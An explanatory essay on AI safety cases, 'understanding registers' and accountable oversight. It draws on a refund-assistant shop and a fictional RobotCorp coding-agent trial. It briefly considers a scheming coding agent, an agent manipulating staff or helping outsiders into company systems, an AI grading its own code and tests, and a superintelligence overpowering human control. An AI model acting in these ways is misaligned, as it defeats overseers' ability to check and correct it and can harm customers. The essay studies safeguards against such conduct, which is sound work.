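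Automation could worsen the paperwork problem, because a shop could now produce a convincing 100-page safety case in an afternoon without anyone having thought about its refunds. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which language models drafted parts of safety cases, but the drafts had problems with accuracy and with linking claims to evidence unless people reviewed them.

The two trials described here do not settle whether safety cases improve decisions. Lee and colleagues measured the consistency of a bid-scoring system, not whether officials made better choices after reading its safety case. Barrett and colleagues showed that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a published argument, but did not show that finding them changed any deployment decision. A direct test would give several groups of managers the same flawed system, give only some groups a safety case for it, and compare how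 often managers approved it with and without one.

The shop could run a smaller test on its own reviewers. Before the approval meeting, someone who won't take part in it could replace one piece of evidence with a test report for last year's model. If nobody objects, the reviewers are probably not checking whether the evidence supports the claims, and the shop should not treat their approval as a reason to switch the assistant on.

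## Registers that record what is not understood

A reviewer may read the safety case carefully enough to spot last year's test report and still not understand the assistant. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that safety cases are becoming less reliable evidence of the understanding they are supposed to demonstrate. Tighter schedules leave less time for scrutiny, experienced engineers retire, and companies buy more of their systems from suppliers. AI tools can also produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. Bloomfield points to UK nuclear guidance, which treats a safety case as a way to show that people understand the risks. If a tool writes the case, it is no longer evidence that they do.

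Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming with AI to describe software whose abilities grow faster than people's understanding of it. The shop took on some of this debt when it accepted date-handling code whose behavior nobody there can predict.

### Understanding enough for a decision

Bloomfield's account of understanding comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, people understand a topic when they can use what they know to reason, explain and act. A manager who can recite the refund limits but cannot say what happens if the payment service fails does not yet have that understanding.

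Elgin also argues that understanding often depends on "felicitous falsehoods", deliberate inaccuracies that make something important easier to see. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) notes that scientists treat gas molecules as perfect spheres. Real molecules are not spheres, but the difference doesn't affect how a gas's pressure changes with its volume. Similarly, a model of a dripping faucet can ignore gravity at the moment a drop breaks off, which helps show why drops of different liquids have the same shape at that point. Elgin thinks scientists should leave out such details because too much information hides the pattern.

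*True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review of Elgin's book, argues that the book's main argument fails and misdescribes what false claims contribute to science. Engineers can use Elgin's idea without settling that dispute, since they only need to ask whether an inaccuracy could change their decision.

The shop used a felicitous falsehood when it imagined the worst possible language model. Nobody expects the vendor's model to behave that way, but pretending that it does shows that the largest possible loss depends on the payment service. "The vendor has not changed the model since the trial", by contrast, is an ordinary assumption that may be true or false. If it is false, the shop's test results are much less useful.

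### Two documents and a list of gaps

Bloomfield proposes two documents to accompany a decision. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for that decision. It builds on a safety case and adds an account of which simplifications the case relies on, how the evidence connects to the real system, and whether the argument is consistent internally and with outside sources. The decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which sets out what they understand, how they can show it, and what they do not understand.

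Bloomfield called this work preliminary. Stephen Barrett, who led the outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument, then developed the method with Bloomfield and four others in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their version requires the decision-maker to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to consider. The shop's finance manager might understand everything about switching the assistant on but never ask whether hiring two more people would solve the same problem.

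Decision-makers show that they understand an argument by tracing its reasoning, explaining it in their own words, predicting the effect of a change, finding weaknesses, and saying how the argument would have to change if the evidence did. Nobody can do all this for every part of a complicated system, so decision-makers may rely on somebody else's understanding if they state why they trust that person. Barrett's team calls this "warranted deference". For example, the finance manager could defer to the engineer who tested the payment ceiling with simultaneous requests. Long chains of deference are harder to justify. The team leaves open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technology chief who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

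The statement includes a register of gaps. For each item, the decision-maker answers two questions:

1. How well do I grasp this: not at all, its role only, partially or fully?
2. Does my decision depend on grasping it?

If the decision does not depend on the item, the people making it record the gap and take no action. If it does, they must close the gap, defer to someone they have stated grounds to trust, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. An "unknown" in an inventory or a coverage figure for a model does not require any of these responses.

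### A coding agent at a robotics company

Barrett's team tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. Over 12 weeks, four team members played the experts who build the safety argument and the managers who rely on it. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The safety claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

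The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming. That argument relied on Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The team also examined four simplifications in the argument, such as treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's. None was accurate enough to count as a felicitous falsehood. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the part of the argument that used the fourth.

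The team then limited the agent to product developers, added checks on all code before it could enter the product, and gave the robots physical limits that no code could override. There was still no evidence that these controls would work, so the team also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence.

The team credits its method with these changes, but nobody compared it with an ordinary safety review. Such a review might have led to the same changes, because Barrett and Bloomfield had found the main weaknesses in DeepMind's argument before the trial began.

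These are some of the entries from the registers:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5's internal architecture | Its role only | No | Recorded; no action |
| Behaviors of a coding agent that nobody has listed | Partial | Yes | Deferred, on the argument that the controls cap the harm whatever the agent does |
| Faulty code in robots already sold | Partial | Not for funding the work, but yes for deployment | Recorded for now |
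| How well the oversight controls perform | Its role only | Yes | Left open |
| Where the 1 in 10,000 target came from | Not at all | Yes | Left open |

The entry on faulty code shows why a register has to state which decision it is meant to inform. RobotCorp can fund more safety work without knowing whether a recall would succeed, but it should find that out before letting the agent write code for sale.

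The decision depended on seven of the registers' ten entries. For six of those, the team copied out the three permitted responses without choosing one. The person responsible for the safety argument still claimed to understand it well enough to continue the investment. This may be because no real money was at stake. A real company would need a rule that nobody can approve anything while such an entry is open.

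### An argument about superintelligence

The team also applied the method to a case with far more uncertainty, the decision whether governments should sign a treaty to stop work toward superintelligent AI. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building such AI with current techniques would cause human extinction.

Barrett's team divided the argument into four claims: current techniques can produce a superintelligence, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it would overpower human control, and people would get no second chance. Even if all four are true, the case for governments signing the treaty also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments have to act now. The team found that the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

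No decision changed in this trial, but the method showed what was missing from the argument for a treaty. It also showed where deference becomes difficult. A head of government can rely on an aircraft engineer with a record of building safe aircraft, but nobody has experience with a superintelligence. The team ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement for this case.

The team designed tests of understanding for RobotCorp but did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet on whether real decision-makers would pass, or whether those who did would decide better. In one test, a manager would explain the system's risks in a page that a production-line worker could follow. In another, an expert would plant errors in a plausible analysis for the manager to find. A third would require predictions about six hidden changes, with a pass mark of five correct or well-reasoned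 answers. However, writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

### Keeping the record current

A Personal Understanding Statement describes what someone understood on the day of a decision, but the vendor could replace the shop's model the next day. Dykstra is more concerned with what happens after the decision. Dykstra argues that understanding of a system will always be partial, but that an organization can make it *accountable* by meeting six conditions. The examples apply these conditions to the claim that at most 0.4 percent of the assistant's refunds to ordinary customers are wrong.

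| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | The figure assumes the same model as in the trial |
| Evidence people can inspect | An auditor can open the 2,995 checked refunds without asking the assistant about them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the figure and answers for it |
| Visible unknowns | The record says that the figure does not cover hostile customers |
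| Ability to act | Staff on duty can stop payments and know when they should |
| Maintenance over time | A new model cancels the figure until the shop repeats the trial |

Dykstra turns these conditions into five design principles:

- People decide in advance what the system may do, and its authority shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. The shop could cut the daily ceiling to $1,000 whenever the refund checks are overdue.
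- Whatever performs an action should not control the evidence about it. The AI tool that wrote the date-handling code should not also write the only tests of that code.
- Each result carries its assumptions, so people can see which results a change has canceled.
- People receive the information their job requires. The finance manager needs the daily total, while an investigator needs the emails the model read.
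- People can still intervene when it matters, and a register shows them where understanding ends.

An employee who sees only a short summary and an "approve" button fails the last of these tests. Dykstra calls such a person a "liability sink", because they take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to judge.

Organizations can use two probes to check whether these arrangements work. One, *evidence linkage*, measures how often people can trace the claims behind an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The shop could pick 50 refunds at random and look for the order record, the emails the model read and a valid test result for each. If it found all three for 45 of them, linkage would be 90 percent.

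*Invalidation latency* is the time between a change and somebody noticing that earlier evidence no longer applies. To measure it, an engineer could edit the prompt in a test copy of the assistant without telling the team, then time how long they take to mark the old results as invalid. Because the refund ceiling applies per day, halving this delay would halve the most the shop could lose before anyone notices. Dykstra has not measured linkage or latency in a real system and says such measures are hard to put into practice.

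### One register for a decision, another for a running system

The register from Barrett's team helps a person decide whether they understand enough to go ahead, while Dykstra's helps an organization run the system afterward. An entry in Dykstra's register can lead the organization to run more tests, restrict the system's authority or refer a question to someone more senior. Entries can also expire, since a gap in understanding that people accept during an emergency may be unacceptable for permanent use.

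The difference matters for gaps that seem harmless. RobotCorp's manager could ignore Gemini's internal architecture because other controls limited the harm. If somebody later removed those controls, the same gap would matter a great deal, but nobody would have a reason to revisit it if the register listed only "no action". Dykstra's version handles such changes better, but it has no fixed set of fields and no test of whether the person responsible understands what they have accepted.

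The shop can combine the two by recording whether the decision depends on each gap, and also what change should reopen the question.

| Gap | Does the decision depend on it? | Limit | Owner | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the language model approves or refuses a refund | No; the payment service enforces the ceiling whatever the model requests | $5,000 a day | Finance manager | The assistant gets another way to pay, or the shop wants to claim that it treats customers fairly |
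| Whether the vendor has changed the model since the trial | Yes; the 0.4 percent figure assumes it has not | $5,000 a day until somebody notices | Lead engineer | The vendor announces a release, or the short daily test gives unusual results |
| Whether the order-lookup tool contains a language model | Yes; the tool supplies the price | $200 per refund and $5,000 a day | Purchasing manager | The lookup company replies, or its tool description changes |
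| How the filter scores messages unlike last quarter's | No; the ceiling works without the filter | A person answers each held message within one working day | Customer service manager | The shop sells a new kind of product or retrains the filter |
| Whether the model gives dangerous advice about damaged goods | Yes | The assistant can send only 20 replies that staff wrote | Product safety manager | Somebody edits a reply or lets the model write its own |

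As long as the model wrote its own replies, the shop could not close the gap on dangerous advice, and nobody had good grounds to vouch for every answer the model might give. The only remaining option was not to deploy the assistant in that form, so the shop restricted it to replies written by staff.

All five entries expire on March 31, when the assistant's approval ends. Somebody then has to decide again whether each gap is acceptable.

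### People overrate their own understanding

Anyone who fills in the "grasp" column is rating their own understanding, and people are often bad at this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, and their ratings fell. This "illusion of explanatory depth" was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

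The same problem can affect judgments about AI. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people how a program had classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its answers for new reviews. Participants who saw a version with added randomness made worse predictions, but felt just as able to predict the program as the others did. Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and doing so correctly was only 0.05.

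Participants also found the program more predictable when they saw explanations as heatmaps instead of bar charts, although the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Still, participants who gave higher predictability ratings predicted somewhat better once Schuff and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as trust. The task was also simple and the answers had no consequences, so a manager who has to sign a safety decision might be more careful.

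Bloomfield expects this illusion and proposes "designed friction", tasks that make people use their understanding instead of rating it, such as having reviewers defend the argument without help from an AI tool. The prediction tests that Barrett's team designed follow the same idea. At the shop, the finance manager could write down what will happen if the payment service can't read the day's total, and an engineer could then cause that failure in a test account. If the manager predicts that payments will continue and they stop, "fully" is the wrong entry for that row.

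### Gaps that nobody lists

A register can contain only the gaps that somebody has thought of, and Dykstra acknowledges that it is partial. The aim is to turn some unknown problems into known ones, so that an organization has fewer unguarded weaknesses and can respond faster to a surprise.

Barrett's team suggests a systematic search, going through every claim and piece of evidence with a fixed list of prompts, such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", as engineers do when they look for hazards in a chemical plant. By comparing the RobotCorp case with UK government guidance on employees who betray their employer, the team also found dangers that the case had missed, including an agent that manipulates staff or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

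The trial also shows why an empty register should not reassure anyone. The person who examined whether RobotCorp was considering the right decision listed no gaps, but felt uneasy that nobody might ever be able to evaluate the agent properly and that RobotCorp would keep postponing the real choice. Under the team's method, unease that remains after investigation should become a defeater, but this concern does not appear in the register.

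The payment ceiling covers some of the gaps that a search misses, but not those that could harm customers in other ways.

People may also know about a gap and leave it out of the register. Dykstra acknowledges that commercial competition, national rivalry and fear of liability all encourage organizations to record too few unknowns, but leaves open how to solve this. Security workers may also hesitate to write "I don't know" if their colleagues admire certainty.

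Barrett's team offers questions for finding a safety case that looks sound only because its writers left out awkward facts. One is whether the argument works only because somebody narrowed the system's boundary. The team reported finding no such problem in its own case, although it had left misuse by people and ordinary coding mistakes to separate safety cases that it never wrote. This was reasonable for a short trial, but in a real company the same choice could hide most of the risk.

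After every incident, the shop could check whether the register already listed the gap that caused it. If the register had listed only two of the last ten such gaps, it would be leaving out too much, whether because staff didn't know about the gaps or because they were reluctant to record them. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the assistant's launch should do the counting.

### Registers written by AI

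An AI tool could fill in the whole register in a few minutes, and the result might make people feel they understood the system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions and their trust in it. The study measured both with ratings, and Schuff and colleagues' results show that such ratings may reveal little about whether people can predict a system. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as answers from outside sources become easier to get.

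Bloomfield lists several ways automated safety cases could fail. The text may be plausible but wrong in ways that reviewers find hard to detect. Reviewers who start from a finished document may also stop having the discussions in which somebody notices an unexpected problem. Producing safety cases faster could then leave an organization worse off, even if the documents are formally correct.

The main reply is to separate the AI from the judgment of its work. Dykstra says that an agent should not control the register used to hold it to account, and that a second model with the same prompts, tools and data is not an independent check. In the RobotCorp case, descriptions and tests written by the coding agent count as evidence only after an independent check, and the safety case is outside the agent's permissions. Barrett's team admits that only a policy enforced this exclusion, so a violation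 might go unnoticed.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between needing an AI to run something and needing it as evidence that the thing is correct. The shop's date-handling code runs without the tool that wrote it, but the shop still depends on the tool for evidence if the tool's own assessment is the only reason to trust the code.

The shop could therefore let an AI tool propose new entries but not close existing ones. Somebody can check an invented gap in a few minutes, but if the tool wrongly closes the entry on the vendor's model, the shop may keep relying on test results for a model it no longer uses. The shop would also need to cap proposals, perhaps at ten a week, because the five owners would soon stop reading a register with 500 rows.
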